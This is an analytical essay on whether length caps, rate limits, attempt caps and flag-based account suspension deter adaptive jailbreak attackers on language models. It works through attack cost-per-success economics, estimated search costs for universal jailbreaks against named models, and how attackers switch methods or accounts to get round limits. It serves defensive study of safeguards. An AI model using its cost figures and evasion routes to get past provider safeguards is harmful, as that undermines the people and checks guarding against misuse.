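# Length caps, rate limits and velocity counters as defenses against adaptive attackers on language models

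## Length caps, rate limits and the attacker's costs

Companies that offer language models over the internet defend them against misuse in two broad ways. Content safeguards are based on what prompts and answers mean. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, or use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch dangerous material in prompts and answers. Structural controls limit the form or volume of use without evaluating what any single prompt means. They may restrict how long a prompt can be, how often a person can ask, or how many suspicious requests an account can make before the company closes it. Structural controls are cheap to run, and most of them apply to a prompt in cipher or an obscure language the same way as to one in plain English. It is less clear whether they make misuse hard or expensive enough to deter attackers, or only move them to other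 methods, accounts and models.

A provider might refuse prompts longer than 4,000 tokens, allow each account fifty requests a day, or suspend an account after twenty flags. A flag is a record that a content safeguard judged a request or answer suspicious. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token is about 3.5 English characters according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so the cap admits prompts of roughly 14,000 characters. That is plenty for a question but a small fraction of the context window, the text a model can take into account when it writes an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, by the figures in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which is 250 times the cap.

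Length caps, rate limits and velocity counters all hinder someone looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. An adaptive attacker is harder to stop, because they learn what the defense is and change their method in response. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a series of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

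That percentage is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains real help within a stated budget. It is the usual measure of an attack, but it leaves out effort. Menon and Cheng (2026) point out in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that a success on the first try counts as much as one that took hundreds of tries. In their tests on Zephyr-7b-beta, a small open model, an attack that rephrased each request once and sent it succeeded about 61% of the time, while another that revised its prompt over twenty rounds reached 60%. A limit of five tries per user would not affect the first attack but might well hinder the second.

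### Four structural controls

| Control | What it limits | When the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|
| Length cap | The size of a prompt, or the number of turns in a conversation | At once, with a new prompt or conversation |
| Rate limit | Requests per unit of time for one account, access key or network address | With waiting |
| Attempt cap | The total number of tries | Never |
| Velocity counter | Some event, such as flagged requests, within a time window; passing a threshold triggers an action | As old events drop out of the window, unless the account is already suspended |

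Real services combine length caps and rate limits. In February 2023 Microsoft limited chat in its Bing search engine to five turns per session and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and its reply (*The new Bing & Edge*). The five-turn rule is a length cap because each message and answer stays in the context window and adds to what the model takes in at the next turn (Anthropic, *Context windows*). The fifty-turn rule is a rate limit. Microsoft said it set the limits because very long chats confused the model, not to stop attackers. Only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty messages or more, so the company expected few users to mind. Anyone who reached the session limit could clear the conversation with a click and start again.

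Two months later, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still listed the turn limit as a remedy for conversations that drift. It separately listed account sign-in, which it did credit with discouraging abuse, and classifiers that flag harmful content. So a limit on form can hinder an attacker even if no one designed it to, and it would be a mistake to assume every cap has a security purpose.

### What the controls do to repeated attempts

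A rate limit delays an attacker. Anthropic says it limits use of its programming interface, through which other companies' software calls its models, to prevent misuse and manage capacity. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "token bucket", in which every request draws on an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. An attacker who uses up the allowance has to wait for more. The monthly spending cap, $500 on the lowest standard tier, also makes an attacker wait, because access returns on the first day of the next month.

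An attempt cap can stop an attacker whom a rate limit would only slow down. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. Under a rate limit of fifty tries a day, the attacker has a 64% chance of success by the end of the first day and a 99.9% chance by the end of a week. Under a cap of fifty tries in total, the chance never rises above 64%. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since some requests probably fail however many times the attacker tries. The cap works only while the provider can recognise a returning person, because the count starts from zero on a new account.

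Customers' needs limit how strict a provider can be. Fifty requests a day may be enough for a consumer chat service, but it would be too low for a business running software on the model. Anthropic's standard limits for its newest models begin at 4,000 requests a minute. At that rate, an attacker paying one cent per request would reach the $500 cap after 50,000 tries, in under 15 minutes. New customers may start with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history of use.

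A velocity counter on flags is an unusual structural control because it depends on a content safeguard to produce the flags. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, starts with classifiers that detect harmful text and grade its severity. Software then scores each customer's pattern of use, with higher scores for frequent or severe detections and for repeated jailbreak attempts. An automated or human review follows. If it confirms that abuse has reached a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may then suspend the customer.

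The same threshold can therefore be strict or nearly worthless, depending on how many attempts the classifier flags. If it flags every jailbreak attempt, the twenty-flag rule closes the account at the twentieth try. By then, an attacker with a 2% chance of success per try has had a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier flags one attempt in ten, the account lasts for about 200 tries and that chance rises to 98%. The rule is probably less effective than these figures suggest, because the attempts that get past the model are likely to overlap with those the classifier misses.

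The provider also needs to know which user to assign the count to. Azure customers can see which of their users repeatedly trigger blocks, but this view relies on user information that customers send with their requests, according to Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*.

### Cost per success

Menon and Cheng try to account for effort in the success rate by reducing the credit for each success according to the number of extra calls to the model, up to a maximum of one fifth. The twenty-round attack on Zephyr used its whole budget every time, so its rate falls by the full fifth, from 60% to 48%. The size of the reduction depends on the penalty they chose and has no natural unit. A price per success is easier to use when judging limits.

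Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use such a price. They study attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, and they define expected cost per success as

average spending per target ÷ attack success rate.

An attacker who tries *N* targets spends *N* times the average cost per target and gets *N* times the success rate in successes, so each success costs the average divided by the success rate. At one cent per attempt and a 2% success rate, a hundred attempts cost a dollar and yield two successes, so each costs 50 cents. If a defense halves the success rate to 1%, each success costs a dollar. Halving the success rate always doubles the cost per success, but the increase may be small. A fall from 90% to 45% raises the cost from 1.1 cents to 2.2.

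Miah and colleagues compare defenses by dividing the cost per success against the defended model by the cost per success against the same model undefended. Their own defense, a content safeguard, trains a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. Across seven attacks, the ratio ranges from 3.1 to 122.

The top figure, 122, comes from an attack whose success rate fell by a factor of 51, from 86.7% to 1.7%, while the average number of attempts per target rose about 2.4-fold (51 × 2.4 ≈ 122). But 1.7% is only two successes out of 120 harmful requests, and a third would have lowered the ratio to about 80. The attacks are also measured in different units (turns for some, whole attempts or rounds of revision for others), so a ratio of 12 on one and 6 on another does not mean that the first costs twice as much in dollars.

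Structural controls affect different parts of the same formula. A length cap may lower the success rate of attacks that need long prompts, or block them entirely, so that the attacker has to use a shorter method with its own cost. A rate limit adds time without changing the monetary cost. If each request has a 2% chance of success and the limit is fifty requests a day, a success takes a day on average.

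An attempt cap raises an attacker's cost per success by making the attacker buy more accounts. Suppose a new account costs a dollar and allows fifty attempts. Each attempt then costs three cents instead of one, and each success costs $1.50 instead of 50 cents, a defended-to-undefended ratio of 3. The additional dollar is the evasion cost, the extra time or money an attacker spends because of safeguards. If accounts were free, the cost per success would stay at 50 cents, however many accounts the attacker had to open.

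### Finding a method and using it

The analysis so far assumes that an attacker pays separately for each success. That is misleading for a universal jailbreak, because most of the expense comes once, in the search. Timm and colleagues estimate the search cost as roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidate methods tried, times the number of attempts per candidate. To save money, the attacker they model first tests each candidate method on eight harmful requests, drops any that fail on more than half of them, and runs the full test of 103 requests only on the rest.

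In July 2026 this cost was between $102 and $206 for xAI's Grok 4.5 in four of five weapons and hacking domains. No candidate reached the universal bar against Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate for those models is at least $14,200 per domain. For hacking requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screened search cost $581, compared with about $6,200 for giving every candidate the full test. All these prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparison than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay.

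With a reusable method, the average cost of a success is the search cost divided by the number of successes, plus the cost of the attempts each success takes. Suppose a $200 search yields a method that works 75% of the time at one cent per attempt. The attempts then cost about 1.3 cents per success. An attacker with a single question pays about $200 for the answer, but the average drops to 21 cents over a thousand successes and 1.5 cents over a hundred thousand. Those successes can be spread across many people, because anyone who copies a method posted online avoids the search cost. Providers limit this somewhat by patching exact prompts that circulate widely, which is why Timm and colleagues expect verbatim public prompts to work less well. After each patch, someone has to pay for at least part of the search again.

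The fifty-request rule mainly hinders attackers who are still searching for a method. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, or about one in sixteen. At that rate, even an attacker who uses as few requests as possible sends at least 220 before confirming a method. A limit of fifty requests a day would spread the search over five days, and an attempt cap of fifty would end it on that account. Someone who already has a method needs one or two requests per question, so neither limit would get in the way.

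### Three views of the limits

People who agree on this accounting can still expect very different results from structural controls. One view is that small costs deter many attackers, who have so little time or money to spare that a modest limit makes an attack no longer worthwhile. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition for a worthwhile attack, which is that its benefit times its chance of success exceeds its cost. A second view is that attackers take whichever route requires the least time and money, so a limit mostly produces displacement, a shift of attacks to another method, account, provider or time. A third view is that limits expose attackers, because working around them takes extra requests and accounts, and every additional call, as Menon and Cheng observe, gives the provider another chance to detect the attack and step in.

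## The case that small costs stop most attackers

People who try to misuse a language model differ widely in skill, patience and money. A provider's limits will barely slow the most capable of them, but supporters of these limits think they can still prevent most misuse by deterring everyone else, such as the person who would give up after a week of refusals or the fraudster whose scheme earns a few cents per victim. The main evidence comes from older kinds of computer crime, in which many attacks that would work never happen.

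### Attacks that do not pay

Most people online come to no harm, even though most take poor precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, tries to explain why. In their book-chapter version of the argument, Florêncio and Herley (2013) cite a survey in which 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users have their accounts hijacked each year. If criminals exploited every weak password, far more people would lose their accounts.

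Their explanation is that someone who attacks a crowd pays to reach every target but earns money from only a few. The attack is worth running if

(1 − *s*) × (sum over all targets of chance of success × gain) > cost of reaching all the targets,

where *s* is the chance that someone else, such as a bank's fraud team, prevents the theft after the break-in. An account with $100 in it and a dog's name for a password looks like easy money. But suppose that 1% of users have such a password, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million users attacked. An attack this simple will also attract rivals. If a hundred criminals try it, they all break into the same accounts and have to share what they find. The average return per user attacked falls to a hundred-millionth of the $100, or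 a ten-thousandth of a cent. The attacker has no cheap way to pick out the careless users in advance, so they escape along with the careful ones.

Costs that recur with every target hurt large-scale attacks most. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of targets. Phishing is an example because doubling the number of recipients costs very little. Any added cost per target removes this advantage. Herley suggests that a small charge per message, an old proposal against spam, might be worth considering for other scalable attacks. An attack that takes effort for each victim can still be profitable, but Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that it needs victims of above-average value whom the attacker can recognise from outside.

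Records of real attacks fit the view that attackers avoid unnecessary work. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied two million attack signatures from the security firm Symantec, which record attempts to exploit particular software flaws. Because writing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, they predicted that mass attackers would be slow to adopt new exploits, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and rarely use more than one flaw in the same version of a program. The data supported all three predictions. Earlier research they cite found that web attackers concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

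Attackers still exploited few of the known software flaws in 2026, even as AI models found flaws at a record pace. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that about 1% of the flaws AI discovered had known attacks.

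These figures support the economic argument less than they appear to, because defenders patch many flaws before anyone can use them, and a list of confirmed attacks leaves out those that nobody noticed. The growth rates also differ between sources. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports a Google finding that exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

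### How much of this applies to language models

Florêncio and Herley's attacker does not know which of a million strangers has a weak password. Someone who wants help from a particular language model has only one target and can keep probing it until something works. Florêncio and Herley treat this as a different problem, in which the attacker looks for the method with the best ratio of success to cost. The outcome then depends on the defender's weakest point, so even slight weaknesses matter. Most careless internet users escape harm, but that is no reason to expect a carelessly defended model to escape it.

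Average earnings per target matter again when an attacker uses the model's help against the public. A fraudster who pays for jailbroken answers has to recover the money from victims, and most of the people he targets will pay nothing. If a scheme earns half a cent per message on average, a cost of one cent per message makes it unprofitable.

But language models also reduce the attacker's other costs, so attacks that used to lose money may become profitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of an attack as profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing the exploit. Criminals have usually treated all victims alike because tailoring an attack to each one took too much human work. A language model can do some of that work. As a test, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million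 emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%, and the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100.

By their estimate, the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. An attack with margins like these is sensitive to small recurring costs. If evading safeguards cost one cent per email, the search would cost another $5,000. But prices per request have been falling, and as they fall, more attacks will be profitable even with the additional cent.

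### A model of attackers who run out of patience

Money is a poor measure of what deters someone who wants to cause mass casualties and expects no profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude such attackers from their argument, along with anyone motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) extends the argument to attackers without a financial motive by counting their time instead of money.

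A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. In this example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice is a "lone wolf" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training and classifiers, and verifies the identity of account holders. It also uses something close to a velocity counter on flagged requests, suspending accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account.

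Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to estimate how much the safeguards reduce risk. Experts first estimate how the time novices are willing to spend before giving up varies from person to person, and express it as a probability density, *f*(*t*). They also estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, both in a world without the AI model, *p*_none(*t*), and in one where the model answers every request, *p*_pre(*t*), where "pre" means before safeguards.

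To find the yearly risk, the developer averages a success curve over all the times that novices might invest, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the expected damage per success, *D*. Without the AI model this is

*R*_none = *aD* ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The risk with a safeguarded model, *R*_post, has the same form but uses a third curve, *p*_post(*t*). The uplift, *R*_post − *R*_none, is the additional damage expected because the model is available.

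The printed formula for *R*_none in the safety case contains *p*_pre where the definitions require *p*_none, apparently by mistake. Anyone who copies it as printed would subtract the risk posed by a model with no safeguards, so the calculated uplift of a safeguarded model could never be above zero.

To obtain *p*_post, the developer needs to know how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Clymer and colleagues write *E*(*r*) for the total time it takes to evade safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice makes *Q* harmful requests a day with an unrestricted model, the first *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point *E*(*r*) days later, so

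*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice using an unrestricted model would have a 10% chance of success by day 10, after thirty requests at three a day. If evading the safeguards adds 20 days, the chance does not reach 10% until day 30. Anyone who gives up before then has a lower chance than they would have had with the unrestricted model. In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk only by making people give up at an earlier stage of the project.

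### How the developer measures evasion time

The developer estimates *E*(*r*) with a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards. They try to obtain answers to a prepared set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained as time passes. Each person produces a separate curve, so the estimate includes differences in skill. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more competent on average than novices and to have at least equal resources, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market. Red team members may also start with the easiest requests. These choices should make the estimated evasion time too short, if anything, and the estimated risk too high.

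Bans need a separate test because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results vary more. In the main test, the developer does not ban anyone. It tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicion. To decide how much time to add, the developer has a second team try to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team could not use.

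This approach measures an account ban in the same unit as a refused prompt. Suppose the rule closes an account after twenty flags, and an attacker has a 2% chance of success per try and is flagged every time. Getting sixty answers takes 3,000 tries on average, which uses up 150 accounts. If each new account takes two hours to obtain, the bans add 300 hours, or more than 37 eight-hour days. If it takes five minutes, they add about 12 hours. The same ban could therefore deter most novices or hardly any, depending on the identity checks for new accounts.

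### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. The time attackers are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so a share *e*^(−*t*/30) of them is still working after *t* days. Attackers succeed if and only if they obtain all 60 answers.

| Safeguards | Time spent on evasion | Total time | Attackers who last |
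|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 20 days | 51% |
| A cost that recurs with each request | 40 days | 60 days | 13.5% |
| A cost paid once, for a reusable jailbreak | 2 days | 22 days | 48% |

Evading the safeguards takes 16 hours per request, which is a weak barrier to getting any one answer. Over the whole project, though, that repeated work stops about three quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. Finding the reusable jailbreak takes 48 hours, three times as long, but stops only about 6% of the same group. At least for long projects, work repeated for every request deters far more attackers than work done once.

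A rate limit could cause the forty-day delay by itself. The earlier limit of fifty tries a day allows one answer a day on average at a 2% success rate, so 60 answers take 60 days instead of 20. A second account would reduce this to 30 days, and 37% of attackers would last that long. With three accounts, the attacker would get three answers a day and lose no time. The deterrent effect of a rate limit therefore depends on the price of accounts. A length cap is more likely to resemble the two-day case, because the attacker has to find a shorter method only once. After that, the cap would keep slowing the attacker only if the shorter method needs more tries or more work per answer.

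A defense can also be useful even if it fails against the best attackers. If one attacker in ten is skilled enough to find the reusable jailbreak in two days, while the rest lose forty days, about 17% of all attackers finish, compared with 51% without safeguards. The skilled attackers make up more than a quarter of those who finish despite the safeguards.

The exponential curve probably makes the safeguards look too effective, because it assumes that attackers give up at the same rate however long they have worked. People who have persisted for two months may be unusually stubborn. Suppose instead that the share still working after *t* days is 20/(20 + *t*). Half of attackers then last 20 days, much as before, but 25% last 60 days, nearly twice as many as in the table. After 380 days, 5% are still working, compared with about three in a million under the exponential curve. Clymer and colleagues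 would rely on experts to estimate attackers' willingness to continue, and they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. A developer who used it would need to try several curves before trusting a result.

### Do attackers act independently?

In the uplift model, attempts are independent, so one novice's discoveries do not help another. That assumption fails if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because a recurring forty-day delay may then shrink to almost nothing for every novice who finds it.

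Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which novices begin their attempts at random times and all the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk rises gradually, because a novice still needs time for the rest of the project. With their example numbers, it takes three months to pass the acceptable level. The developer in the safety case promises to respond within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. Long projects thus give the developer time to act even after evasion has become easy.

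The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. This seems optimistic, because news of a working method could attract people who would never have searched for one, and they might all begin in the same week.

Allodi and colleagues' model suggests that even one-time costs can hold attackers back. In the model, attackers delay adopting a new exploit because its initial cost is large. They can wait because their old exploit still works on many machines, whereas an attacker whose only jailbreak has stopped working has to bear the cost of another or give up. Mass attackers also mostly take their tools from a shared pool instead of developing them, so few of them would bear the full cost of a replacement.

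### Is time the main cost?

Clymer and colleagues assume that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This makes safeguards easier to compare, but an hour of waiting is less discouraging than an hour of work. Software can send fifty requests every morning while the attacker does something else, so a forty-day delay of this kind would probably discourage fewer people than forty days of writing prompts by hand.

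Fear may deter people more than lost time does. In the safety case, a human reviewer looks at the most serious incidents and reports the user to the authorities. Some novices would presumably stop after the first warning, even if they had lost only a few minutes. The uplift model would underestimate how much warnings affect them.

A novice could also buy a jailbreak instead of spending a long time searching for one. To prevent this, the hypothetical developer offers rewards for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls to a level that a novice might pay. A budget just under $30,000 would pay for more than a hundred searches at FAR.AI's estimated price for a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 in most domains, and for about two at its minimum estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Novices would not have FAR.AI's tools, but a lack of money is still unlikely to stop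 them from jailbreaking some models.

### Do attackers need many requests?

Small delays add up only if the attacker faces them many times. Suppose the attacker in the worked example needs three answers instead of sixty. Without safeguards, the project takes one day, and 97% of attackers last that long. Evading the safeguards takes 16 hours per request, which adds two days, and 90% of attackers last the full three. The safeguards therefore eliminate about one in fifteen of these short projects, compared with three quarters of the long ones.

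Clymer and colleagues themselves say their safety case is "difficult to justify" if a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They add that it works poorly for harms that happen within days, since the developer may not have time to respond, and they leave these cases as an open question. In their main example, they assume that a novice must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to have any chance of success. That may be reasonable for building a weapon in a laboratory, but it is much less reasonable for writing a fraudulent email or a short piece of malicious code.

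The number of requests a harmful project needs also depends on the model. A model that can carry out a long task from one instruction may do in a single request what used to take dozens. A cost per request then deters attackers less, even if the provider has not weakened any safeguard. A limit on total text or computing time would be harder to get around in this way than a limit on the number of requests.

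### Why state-backed teams are different

A state-backed team does not fit a model of lone novices with limited savings. Its members are salaried, so they are unlikely to quit because a project takes two months instead of three weeks. If such teams were willing to continue for two years on average, 97% would last 20 days and 92% would last 60. Ten people sharing the work could also get through forty days of evasion in about four, and each could use several accounts. A red team with more skill and resources than a novice may still fall well short of professionals, so its results would not give a reliable *E*(*r*) for them.

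Another reason to leave these teams out is that they may not need the AI model. If a team would probably succeed without it, *p*_none is already high and the uplift is small. Carlini and colleagues took this position on financial and state-backed attacks in 2025. They thought nation-states already had the resources they needed and were unlikely to gain much from the language models of the time, which were worse than human experts at finding software flaws. Hinton reports that by October 2026 Talos was describing a surge in the number of flaws found by AI, so it is no longer safe to assume the uplift for expert teams is small.

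The economic studies exclude the same attackers. Florêncio and Herley leave out "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for highly capable groups that pursue chosen targets over a long period. Allodi and colleagues also separate these groups from mass attackers and say they account for only a small fraction of attacks. The groups' share of the harm could be much larger. A limit that stopped nine in ten attackers would work well against fraud, but it might do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe if most of that risk came from the remaining tenth.

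Even among ordinary criminals, the absence of one kind of attack does not mean that the defense has prevented a crime. Florêncio and Herley describe how researchers found a way to make European payment terminals accept a stolen chip card without the correct PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because the same terminals accepted American cards without this protection.

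## The case that attackers simply change method

Criminals left the flaw in European payment terminals alone because they had an easier way to steal. Sceptics of structural controls argue that people who misuse language models will likewise switch methods when a limit makes one harder, so the amount of misuse will barely change. British banks saw criminals switch methods when they began asking for PINs instead of signatures. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that fraud in shops declined, but fraud at overseas cash machines and in purchases without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had correctly expected losses from stolen cards to fall within the UK, but had not expected criminals to change tactics so quickly.

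### The cheapest-route argument

The argument starts from four premises. A provider has to set its limits before the attack comes. Attackers can find out what the limits are, if only by running into them. Several methods can produce the same harmful answer, and attackers use whichever one costs least. If all this is true, the cost of an attack is the smallest of the costs of the *n* available methods:

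*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

Suppose *c*₁ is the lowest cost and *c*₂ the next lowest. A control that adds *d* to the cost of the first method, without affecting the others, raises *C* by *d* or *c*₂ − *c*₁, whichever is smaller. Even making the first method impossible raises *C* by no more than *c*₂ − *c*₁.

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) gives the example of a thief who wants to open a safe without special equipment. The cheapest way is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably because the thief would hire thugs to make threats instead.

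The same arithmetic applies to a language model. In an invented example, an attacker can get one harmful answer in three ways. A long prompt costs 20 cents and always works. A short prompt costs one cent and works 2% of the time, so a success costs 50 cents on average. A prompt that a second model rewrites after each refusal costs 20 cents a try and works 10% of the time, so a success costs $2 on average. The provider can add a length cap that blocks the long prompt, an attempt cap of fifty per account, or both. New accounts cost a dollar, so the attempt cap adds two cents to the cost of each try.

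| Method | No limits | Length cap | Attempt cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | $0.20 | Blocked | $0.22 | Blocked |
| Short prompt, repeated | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Rewritten prompt | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| **Cheapest available** | **$0.20** | **$0.50** | **$0.22** | **$1.50** |

Alone, the length cap adds 30 cents to the cost of an attack, which is the difference in cost between the two cheapest methods. The attempt cap triples the cost of repeating the short prompt, but alone it adds only two cents to an attack because the attacker still uses the long prompt. Together the limits add $1.30, about four times the sum of their separate effects. A provider that tested each limit alone might wrongly conclude that neither was worth having.

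Making one method more expensive soon stops helping, because the attacker can switch to the next cheapest. If accounts cost $5 instead of $1, repeating the short prompt would cost $5.50 per success, but the attacker could switch to rewritten prompts and pay $3. In Böhme and Moore's model, attackers use the cheapest method only if it is profitable, so a $3 cost would deter someone who expects to make $1 from the answer but not someone who expects to make $10.

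### When the argument fails

All three methods need an account, so raising the price of accounts makes all of them more expensive. In Schneier's trees, an attack costs as much as the cheapest method if the thief can choose among several, but as much as all the steps combined if the thief must complete every one. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* makes a similar objection to the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. It argues that well-designed systems have spare protection, like a plane that can lose an engine and keep flying. An attacker may have to open an account, get past a classifier, overcome the model's refusal training and get the answer past another classifier. A trick that defeats one does not necessarily help with the rest.

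A limit on attempts can also affect many methods at once if they all depend on learning from failure. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested AI attackers that observe a model's responses and change their approach between rounds. The attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first attempt counted. But a strict attempt cap, like the fifty-request rule, would mostly hinder people who are still looking for a method.

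The formula also wrongly treats all answers as equally useful. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then measured how often the models were right after a jailbreak. All the attacks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with many examples reduced accuracy only a little, while having a second model rewrite the request reduced it a great deal. In the worked example, a 92% loss would raise the price of a correct answer obtained with a rewritten prompt from $2 to $25, even if the model would otherwise always be right. The attacker might also be unable to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

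More capable models lose much less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. A 7.7% loss would raise the $2 price to only $2.17. The strongest attack in the study, an automated search for text that gets past a classifier, evaded Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%.

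Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce the quality of the model's answers more. Most of the jailbreaks they tested were ciphers, which the model has to decode before it can answer. A length cap that blocked these might push attackers towards methods that give better answers, whereas one that blocked Nikolić and colleagues' many-example prompts might push them towards methods that give worse answers. Quality may still matter for longer projects. In a preliminary test with Opus 4.6 as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

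### Finding the next method

The argument that attackers will take the next easiest route depends on their already knowing the alternatives. Ordinary criminals often do not, which seems to be one reason they move less than people expect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. Researchers looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the reverse, a benefit that spread beyond the project's target crimes or places. In a smaller set of 13 studies, projects usually prevented more crime than they displaced. Even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new places or learn new techniques, and many casual offenders do not bother. These figures may understate displacement, because some offenders move to places with no data or to crimes that are harder to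 detect, such as internet fraud.

People who attack language models can look up their next method. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) let an attacker choose from 30 published attacks, with at most five attempts per harmful request. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trying the attacks in order of past success worked 36% of the time on the first attempt and 77% within five. When a language model chose the order, these figures rose to 39% and 79%. Each attempt was one run of an attack, which can involve several requests to the model, so a cap of five requests would be stricter.

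Adding a defense made the old ranking less reliable. With one content safeguard in place, an attacker who relied on past success rates did 19 percentage points worse on the first attempt than one who let a language model choose. Within five attempts, the difference was only 5 points. The setback was a few attempts, much less than the weeks a burglar might spend getting to know a new neighbourhood.

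Limits on use may also change which attacks work best. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares 11 attacks with equal numbers of calls to the target model, and their ranking changes substantially with the number of calls allowed. Some simple methods, including handwritten templates and random variations of a prompt, remain competitive with attacks that use a second language model. A sceptic can reasonably expect at least one simple method to remain effective under a new limit.

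Attackers are less likely to simply change method when the model is among the best defended. Based on estimates by Timm and colleagues, an attacker who lost a working method against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might have to pay for a long search. The difference in cost between the two cheapest methods could be thousands of dollars for one model and a few cents for another, in which case the same length cap would affect the two models very differently.

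Providers can also respond when attackers change method. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces 25 possible threats, and in each of many rounds an attacker exploits the cheapest one left open. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender can only estimate it. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all protections at the start protects against 12 threats, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31% return on security spending. A defender who can add protection later starts with only nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but earns a 53% return because the attacks show which weakness to fix next.

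A company can change a usage limit much faster than a bank can replace its terminals, so it may do well to wait and see what attackers do before adjusting its structural controls. But the company has to notice the attacks. Banks hear about fraud from their customers, whereas there may be nobody to complain when a model gives a harmful answer to someone who wanted it.

### Five kinds of displacement

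Criminologists distinguish changes in the time, place, target, tactics and type of crime. For language models, a more useful list is changes in method, account, provider, time and target. Each structural control makes some of these changes more attractive to attackers than others.

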